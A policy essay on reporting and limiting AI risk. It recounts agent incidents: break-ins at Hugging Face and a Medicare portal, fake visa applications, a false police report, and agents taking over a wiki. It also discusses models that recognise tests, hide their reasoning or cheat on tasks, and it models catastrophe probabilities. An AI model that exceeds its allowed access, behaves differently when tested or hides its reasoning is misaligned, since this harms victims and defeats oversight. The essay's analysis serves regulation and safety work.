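| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | May 11 to July 2 | Outside researchers published it on September 4 |
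| Anthropic agents submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Anthropic found them in late September, and the case became public in October |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | OpenAI had found it by August 12 and told the government on September 10 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models had done it |

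The law firm Sibenco gives the dates in July when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their cases. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune give the dates of the Hugging Face attack and announcement, and Anadolu Agency traced Anthropic's three break-ins back to April. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* gives the date Anthropic discovered the visa applications, and adds that a model falsely reported a killing to Philadelphia police.

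Safety managers have a natural unit for counting workplace injuries, because each injury happens to one person. It is harder to decide what counts as one AI incident. On the German wiki, researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI calls the whole episode "the wiki incident", but another developer could report it as 3,103 incidents, one for each agent.

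The Medicare case is the best documented. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past training and test runs and had recorded the break-in by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

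OpenAI said it had spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was slow too. According to Information Age, Services Australia overlooked the email for almost a day and a half and didn't confirm the flaw until September 15. The prime minister's office learned of it on September 19, nine days after the email. A Services Australia official also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the agency's agreement, which suggests that a victim may want to keep an incident quiet as much as the developer does.

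On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It had discovered at least two of them on May 25, nearly four months earlier (Financial Express, *Self-generated prompts & deception*). Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

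### Which incidents developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving their most powerful general-purpose models without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity, and calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

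These deadlines are strict, but it is often unclear whether they apply. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Code sets no deadline for incidents like the wiki one. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on that incident, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may not be covered.

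California has required AI incident reports since January 2026. They are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control must be reported if it kills or injures someone, and deception must be reported if a model uses it against its own developer to undermine safety controls. An agent that enters a statistics website and hurts nobody may fit neither description.

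Congress has not passed an AI incident reporting law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. One bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). After the visa applications became public, a White House task force called reporting a national security duty but named no penalty for failing to report (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). Australia announced in November that it would require rapid notification but has not published a draft law. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament they would welcome such a law, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

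OpenAI's procedure, announced with the six cases, covers more than these laws seem to. It includes incidents that harmed nobody and fit no pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outsiders, probably including the Medicare case, can take longer. Delaying publication is reasonable because announcing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it would help criminals, but that doesn't justify waiting a month to tell the victim privately.

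### What a rising count means

More reports can mean more harm or better reporting. American hospitals show how large the effect of better reporting can be. Federal inspectors found in 2012 that hospitals had failed to record 86 percent of the harm their patients suffered. In data from 2018, the share had fallen to 49 percent (TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*). If 1,000 patients had suffered harm in each period, the recorded count would have risen from 140 to 510 with no change in safety. The hospitals also had a problem of definition like the EU's, because staff didn't consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm.

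For AI agents, the count is a product of four things:

reports = runs × incidents per run × share found × share disclosed

In a hypothetical example, a developer doubles its runs and halves the number of incidents per run, so the true number of incidents stays the same. The share of incidents it finds rises from 10 to 40 percent, and the share of those it discloses rises from 20 to 80 percent. Reported incidents would then rise sixteenfold.

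Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when it searched billions of old runs and lowered its bar for disclosure. Some of the increase in reported incidents may still be real. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. If so, a later fall in the count might mean that developers had built better barriers around their agents, but that the agents were still just as likely to cross a weak one.

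Outsiders can help to separate harm from reporting, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose independent researchers find 15 incidents by searching public websites, and a regulator discovers that 10 of them were already in the developer's private log. The log then seems to hold about two-thirds of all incidents. If it lists 40, the estimated total is

40 × 15 / 10 = 60

The estimate will be too low if the developer and the researchers both tend to notice the most obvious cases. A regulator who repeated the estimate each year could still see whether the log was growing because it had become more complete.

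The incident count would become unreliable if it were made a target. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it looked for incidents, and a developer that paid a fine for each one would save money by not looking. Losing these reports would be serious because the incidents are near misses, closer to the vapor releases at Texas City than to cut hands. A developer might also have reasons to report more. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that both companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders shortly before selling shares to the public.

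A regulator could penalize companies for reporting incidents late rather than for reporting many of them. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia's review of the Medicare case recommended considering compulsory reporting with time limits and exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Such protections encourage honest reporting, but if they are too broad, a company could escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it first. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force, is stricter about agents that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

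Companies could game a deadline too. If it runs from when a developer discovers an incident, the developer can put off deciding that it has discovered one. Regulators should therefore also record the time since the incident itself, which was 83 days in the Medicare case, compared with 29 days since discovery.

### Models that recognize tests

Testers can give a model a chance to misbehave and watch what it does, without waiting for an incident. The 22 experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) were wary of relying on the results. Test scores are most useful for showing that a model has an ability, and are poor evidence of how often anyone would use that ability or how much damage would follow. Participants also worried that developers would game the tests and that models would recognize them.

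In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate at which the model recognized tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, as drivers do when they see a speed camera. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks its instructions in 4 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share r of the tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is

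4% × (1 − r)

When r rises from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls from 3.9 percent to 3.2 percent. The developer could announce a 19 percent improvement even though nothing had changed in ordinary use. If r reached 95 percent, the measured rate would be one-twentieth of the true rate.

A model that recognizes a test might take more risks if it treats the supposed victims as imaginary, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Testers can look for signs that a test exaggerates or understates the danger by comparing its results with records of the model's ordinary work.

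The rate of recognition is hard to measure. Developers have relied heavily on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Business Standard, unnamed sources told Axios that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or misleading the people who check it. Anonymous claims deserve caution, but OpenAI has itself disclosed cases of models trying to conceal mistakes during training.

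Workplace injury records go wrong because people misreport. A roofer may hide a cut, for example, and an employer who stops punishing workers for reporting injuries will hear about more of them. The same remedy works on an AI developer's staff but not on its models, which could themselves hide bad behavior. If a developer trains a model to set off fewer alarms in a monitoring program, the training rewards undetected bad behavior as much as good behavior. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests, but an AI model could learn to behave better during tests without anyone at the company intending it.

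### How the scoring rule changes the result

Testers can know exactly what a model did and still disagree about its score. METR, one of the organizations now assessing OpenAI's safeguards, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

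A hypothetical example shows how a rule can matter this much. A model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completing 40 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% |
| Count it as success | 70% |

Under the first rule, the model's time horizon is shorter than the length of these tasks, because it completes fewer than half of them. Under the other two rules, it is longer. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but a safety tester may care more about what the model can do, even by forbidden means.

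If a regulator capped the time horizon of models that companies may release, developers would prefer the first rule, under which a model that cheated more often could look safer. The regulator would have to set the rule before seeing the results. It would also have to set the test conditions, since an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* warns that an agent may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards.

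### Thresholds that a model hasn't crossed

A developer can also report that its model has not crossed a danger threshold. The developer usually makes that judgment itself, and the result can depend on how thoroughly it tests. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of 50. A team that tries 20 times has a 67 percent chance of seeing no success, since 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. It would need about 150 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. If crossing the threshold would delay a release, the company has a reason to stop at 20, even though its customers may later make thousands of attempts.

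This makes "no thresholds crossed" an even worse target than "no incidents". The victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did, and the agents on the German wiki left edits that strangers could find. An unreleased model's abilities leave no such evidence outside the company. Developers sometimes report against their own interest, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical", but outsiders can check a claim that a model is below a threshold only if the developer lets them test it.

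## Whether AI should aim at zero, set a tolerance or do both

Incident counts, test scores and thresholds that haven't been crossed are all weak evidence about catastrophic risk, so developers and regulators have to choose an aim before they can measure the risk well. They can learn from zero-harm programs on roads and in workplaces only to the extent that an AI catastrophe resembles a car crash or an industrial accident.

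### How an AI catastrophe differs from a road death

Sweden has about 200 road deaths a year. Officials can study each one, rebuild a junction, and see whether fewer people die there. Even after a terrible year on the roads, the country can try again.

If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not investigate the failure and use the findings to prevent another. Even a catastrophe that humanity survived would probably be the first of its kind, so developers have no earlier cases to estimate its likelihood from.

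Harm from AI could also reach much further. The American nuclear safety goals cover only people who live near a reactor. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected computer. Most of the people at risk cannot vote in the countries where the developers work. Road users and workers don't fully consent to their risks either, since a pedestrian has to cross the street and a roofer needs his wages. But they get some benefit from the dangerous activity and can vote for a government that would change the rules.

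No country can do without roads, but people can avoid some AI risks by not building the system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same observation about particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. If the fears were justified, physicists could remove the danger by leaving the machine switched off. AI developers are in a harder position, because a developer that stops will still face the risks its rivals create. It also gives up whatever the system would have done for medicine or science.

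The lessons about how people behave apply best to AI. Staff who lose money by reporting a problem have a reason to hide it, whether they work in construction or software, and executives in any industry can mistake fewer small failures for a lower chance of a large one. The Swedish method of approaching zero by correcting failures year after year applies poorly to the catastrophes that Sam Altman says he won't accept, and better to the scams and ordinary hacks he is willing to tolerate.

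### The case for refusing any catastrophic risk

Some supporters of a zero aim hold that no benefit, however large, can justify certain harms. Governments have acted on this view in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it. Jackson and colleagues compare proposed "red lines" for AI with these treaties. The moral claim is stronger because the people at risk haven't consented. A worker can accept a dangerous job for higher pay, but an AI developer can't get the agreement of eight billion people or compensate them if they die.

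The argument also depends on the factual claim that advanced AI has a serious chance of causing such harm. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. His figure is a personal judgment rather than a calculation, but if it were ten times too high, the chance would still be 1 to 2 percent.

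A red line forbids a particular AI ability or behavior, regardless of the safeguards around it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed five. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists them in full. Under their proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or act to unduly increase its own power. No system should give people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines. A separate appeal, *Red Lines*, urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026.

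Other campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* proposes keeping the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. In the campaign's own polling, 64 percent agreed with this position and 5 percent supported the status quo, as the blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's poll is weak evidence that voters would accept the drawbacks of a ban, but it doesn't support the idea that the public has consented to the race to build superintelligence.

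*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have taken up the idea in bills. The American bill, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department had a safety review in place (HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*). Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments shouldn't wait for another warning shot. This argument is stronger for AI than it would be for road safety, because an AI catastrophe may allow no second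 attempt.

Critics can reply that zero risk, taken literally, forbids all development, since any model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. The same is true of almost anything people do. Ord and colleagues faced this objection about dropping a pencil, which could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. That answer works for pencils but less well for advanced AI models, because people have described plausible ways for a model to cause a catastrophe and nobody has done so for a pencil.

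Another answer, from *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that worrying about tiny probabilities is beside the point when experts claim that the probability of an AI disaster is far from tiny. This is a good defense of caution, but it depends on distinguishing serious chances from negligible ones, and anyone who does that has accepted some level of risk. A person who considers a 10 percent chance outrageous and a one-in-a-trillion chance not worth discussing has a tolerance somewhere in between, even if she can't say where.

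A looser version of zero, such as a company's promise to do all it can to prevent a catastrophe, avoids forbidding everything. But it may not rule anything out, because the company can say before every release that it has kept the promise. Red lines are firmer because testers can, at least in principle, check whether a model has a given ability, but somebody still has to enforce them. OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated Critical for hacking, arguably crosses the scientists' line on cyberattacks, but OpenAI still released a version of it.

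Lawmakers also have to decide which systems a ban would cover. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems with "precursors" of superintelligence, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might qualify, so a bill its supporters describe as a ban on future superintelligence could cover models that companies already use.

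Even a prohibition implies a tolerance for some risk if people can lift it. Suppose nine out of ten experts agreed that a superintelligent system had less than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Campaigners would have to decide whether that counted as a consensus that the system was safe. Similarly, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to show that their systems won't cross the lines, for example through "quantitative guarantees", which require someone to set a number.

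The strongest feature of a conditional ban is that it shifts the burden of proof. It would stop a company from going ahead when nobody knows how dangerous its model is, whereas most current rules let the company proceed.

### The case for stating a number

Anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some risk, and supporters of a stated tolerance think it is better to say how much. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by the nonprofit SaferAI, describes an argument its staff have often run into. One person says a company's planned safeguards are too weak because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5 percent. When asked, he says this is acceptable because he doubts anyone could get it much lower and thinks inaction is at least as risky.

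A 5 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected 50,000 deaths. The two people's apparent disagreement about safeguards was really about how likely the attack was and how much risk to accept. Better tests of the model could help with the first question but not the second. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company operates with some risk tolerance whether or not it states one.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for applying a risk tolerance. A developer first states its tolerance, such as a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in damage. Experts then estimate how capable a model can become before the risk exceeds that figure, and how good the safeguards must be from then on. In a hypothetical example, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a hacking test, would need to have a specified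 level of security in place or halt development until it did.

Setting any two of ability, safeguards and tolerated risk also sets the third. A company that publishes an ability threshold and a list of safeguards has therefore chosen a tolerance, even if nobody there has calculated it.

Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a single budget that a developer can divide among dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues describe how American launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for a rocket's debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these limits with one of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. Without a combined limit, an AI company could divide one danger into ten scenarios, apply the full limit to each, and allow itself ten times the risk.

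Koessler and colleagues add that a company that sets its tolerance in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps the company see whether it is spending too much on one danger and too little on another. They still recommend that companies mostly base decisions on capability thresholds for now, and use the tolerance to help set those thresholds.

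They hold back because risk estimates for AI are unreliable. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model's possible failures are much harder to specify because it works in open-ended settings. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts agreed that the lack of reliable methods makes risk limits hard to use (1.23). Their average rating was exactly 0 on whether a model that exceeds a limit should automatically be barred from release.

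SaferAI replies that early nuclear risk estimates were also poor, and that they improved because publishing them let outsiders criticize them. The comparison is encouraging, but AI risk is harder to estimate because nuclear engineers could collect failure records for thousands of pumps and valves, while nobody has similar records for the ways a model might escape human control.

A rough risk estimate can be enough to show that an AI system exceeds a limit, even when it isn't precise enough to show that the system meets one. Suppose assessors put a model's yearly risk of catastrophe somewhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000. If the limit is one in a million per year, they don't need a more precise estimate to fail the model, because even their lowest figure is ten times too high.

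Conflicts of interest are a more practical problem. The surveyed experts agreed strongly that such conflicts can influence how people set thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning the steps of a scenario to different assessors. One group might estimate the chance that terrorists obtain a dangerous pathogen and another the chance that they manage to release it, so nobody can adjust the total to get the answer they want. This would help only if the company couldn't choose assessors it expected to be lenient.

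The hardest objection to setting a tolerance is that it isn't obvious who has the right to decide that a one in a million chance of mass death is acceptable for a woman in Nairobi. Other industries' limits vary too widely to settle this. In one review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Shipping regulators have weighed lives against the industry's revenue, but an AI company's revenue is a poor measure of the value of a scientific advance that everyone can use for free.

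However, every alternative also involves deciding for her. A company that releases a model without stating a number has accepted a risk on her behalf, and a government that bans the model may deny her a medicine. If the number is published, she can at least see the decision and object to it.

### Five developers over twenty years

A limit that sounds strict for one company can be lax for the public. If each of n developers has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years is

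1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Five developers over 20 years make 100 developer-years. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 per developer-year, the chance of at least one over the whole period is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. At one in a million per developer-year, it is about 0.01 percent.

| Yearly chance for each developer | One developer | Five developers | Twelve developers |
|---|---|---|---|
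| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.024% |

Each of the five developers in the top row could truthfully tell a legislature that it has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe in any given year. The public would still face nearly a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophe over two decades.

The developers' risks may not be independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safeguard and always failed in the same year, the chance of a catastrophe over 20 years would be 2 percent instead of 9.5 percent. But a shared flaw could make the catastrophe much worse, because every developer's systems would fail at once.

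A regulator should therefore set the total risk first and then divide it among developers. If a government decided that the public should face at most a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over 20 years, and five companies were developing AI throughout that period, each company could be allowed a risk of about one in 100,000 per year. With a sixth company, each company's limit would have to fall to about one in 120,000.

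Even one in a million may be too much if the catastrophe is large enough. Ord and colleagues reason that a chance p of killing N people is at least as bad as the certain loss of N × p lives. If each of five developers had a one in a million chance per year of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be

5 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000 deaths a year

That is slightly more than the 36,000 people who died on American roads in 2019. It also leaves out the future generations who would never be born, a loss that Ord and colleagues think may be even greater.

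### When the safety assessment is wrong

A developer might claim a much lower risk, such as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is only the risk if the assessment behind it is sound. The full risk is

(risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if wrong × chance it is wrong)

Suppose an assessment has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be one in 10. The possibility of error alone adds 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, to the total risk, so the total can't be lower than that, however small the developer's own figure is. Someone who reads "one in a billion" in the report should act as if the risk were about 100,000 times higher.

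A one in 1,000 chance of error is a low estimate for a risk assessment. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also estimate from hospital studies that staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill the patient. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

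Collider safety is an example closer to an AI safety case. A key paper on the safety of the collider at Brookhaven in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent. The collider had run for five years before other researchers noticed a real flaw. The safety argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. The researchers corrected the argument and still found a tiny risk.

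Physicists have claimed even smaller risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one gave a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black hole disaster. With a figure that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that he was mistaken.

If an assessment that puts the risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower, because the estimate is already so close to zero. A flawed estimate of 30 percent could just as easily overstate the danger as understate it.

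AI assessments are probably wrong far more often than one time in 1,000, since researchers don't yet agree on how to do them. If one in 10 were wrong, and a wrong assessment meant a one in 10 risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be at least one in 100. An error could also last for years. In the example of five developers at one in a million a year, suppose each developer's assessment has a separate one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong one means a one in 10 risk every year. If nobody discovers the errors, the chance of catastrophe over 20 years rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.45 percent.

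Developers can lower this floor by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that black holes that didn't evaporate would be harmless, because otherwise certain dense stars would not have survived as long as they have. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the floor drops to one in 10 million.

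The arguments have to be independent. If 5 percent of the errors in one would also undermine the other, the floor is about one in 200,000, or 50 times higher. An AI company might argue that its model can't make a weapon and that it wouldn't try to. If both claims rest on tests that the model can recognize as tests, both could easily be wrong at once.

The limits of risk assessment make a strict tolerance more like a conditional prohibition. If a government will accept at most a one in a million chance of human extinction, and no assessment can support a figure below one in 10,000, developers cannot build the system until they have much better evidence. That is roughly what campaigners for a prohibition demand. A tolerance is more permissive than a ban only if regulators accept the developer's figure without checking it or set a higher limit.

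### A zero aim over a falling ceiling

A government could combine a zero aim with a limit that gets stricter over time. Developers would have to stop if they reached the limit, and the zero aim would mean they were expected to keep reducing risk even while within it. British law already works somewhat like this through its rule that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The experts in the survey supported both parts of that rule, the ceiling (1.25) and the duty to keep reducing risk below it (0.90).

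Lowering the limit over time makes a large difference to the total. If five developers stay at one in 1,000 per year, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 9.5 percent after 20 years and 39 percent after a century. Any constant limit, however low, eventually leads to near-certain disaster if the companies use all of it. Suppose instead that the limit halves every year. The sum of the yearly risks for each developer is then

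0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.002

so the total for five developers never exceeds about 1 percent, no matter how long they continue. This gives a zero aim a more exact meaning for rare events than it has had so far, because the yearly risk approaches zero fast enough for the total to stay small. It also shows how much the starting point matters, since half of that 1 percent comes in the first year.

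The schedule would soon run into the problem of mistaken assessments. By the fifth year, the limit would be one in 16,000, below the floor of one in 10,000 in the earlier example. A developer could then comply only by finding better evidence or by not running the system. Regulators should not let the stated limit keep falling while the quality of the evidence stays the same.

Sweden aims for zero road deaths but also sets an interim target of 133. An AI developer could similarly say that no catastrophe is acceptable while permitting a one in 1,000 chance of one, though some people will find this contradictory. Swedish roads stay open when the country misses its target, but an AI developer that exceeds its limit would have to stop for the limit to be more than an aspiration.

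A company that has both a zero aim and a risk limit could also misuse them by quoting the aim to the public and the limit to its inspectors. Publishing the two together would make it harder for the company to describe its product as having zero risk.

The most serious objection is that a falling limit on risk can delay the benefits of new models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would help doctors save 100,000 lives a year, that the limit delays it by a year, and that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, it saves an expected 800,000 lives and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even reduction is one in 80,000, so someone who thinks the extra safety work achieves less than that should oppose the delay.

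People who think nobody may trade off such harms at all will reject this calculation, even when it favors them. They can still support a falling limit as the quickest way to get what they want, just as someone who opposes all road deaths can support a target of 133 deaths. But they would have reason to insist on a ban wherever the limit could not realistically be made low enough.

### Who should set, check and enforce a limit

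The surveyed experts strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The survey is only suggestive, because fewer than half of the people invited took part and many came from one international policy network.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until that happens, they want each company to state its own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety, and recommend a margin of safety to allow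 for uncertainty. If the public limit were one in 100,000, for example, a regulator might require the assessed risk to be below one in a million.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. Landes describes the Trump administration as treating advanced AI as part of a strategic competition with China, and a government that wants to win such a competition has a reason to set a loose limit. An elected legislature should therefore decide how much total risk the public may face, after hearing from a broad panel, and publish its reasons. A regulator can then do the technical work of dividing that total among developers.

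The people who check compliance should be independent of the developer and its funding. "Verifiable by external actors" received more support than any other statement in the survey (1.56), and the experts wanted accredited third parties to do the verification (1.28). Newman and colleagues doubt that industry bodies qualify, because the leading developers provide nearly all of these bodies' money. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and choose the assessors itself. Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting the assessors into a "blue" team that estimates the risk as objectively as it can and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real. Each team would criticize the other's work.

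Assessors need to begin before training because, as Campos and colleagues note, people could lose control of an AI model while a company is still training it. An aircraft, by contrast, endangers passengers only once it flies. Most of the preparation, such as setting the tolerance and planning safeguards, doesn't require a finished model, so starting early need not cause much delay.

Enforcement also has to come early. Fines work for ordinary accidents because the company survives to pay them and has a reason to do better next time. Fines are no use after an irreversible catastrophe, so the regulator needs the power to stop training, block a release and shut down a model already in use. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Penalties that severe could deter reckless executives, but they could also discourage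 engineers from reporting mistakes.

One country can enforce a limit only on the developers it can reach. Suppose three of the five developers come under a strict law and reduce their yearly risk to one in a million, while the other two work elsewhere and stay at one in 1,000. The chance of a catastrophe over 20 years falls from 9.5 percent to about 3.9 percent. That is a large improvement for one country to make, but almost all the remaining risk comes from the two developers outside the law. Only an international agreement could bring them under the same limit, and the bill instructs the American government to seek one.
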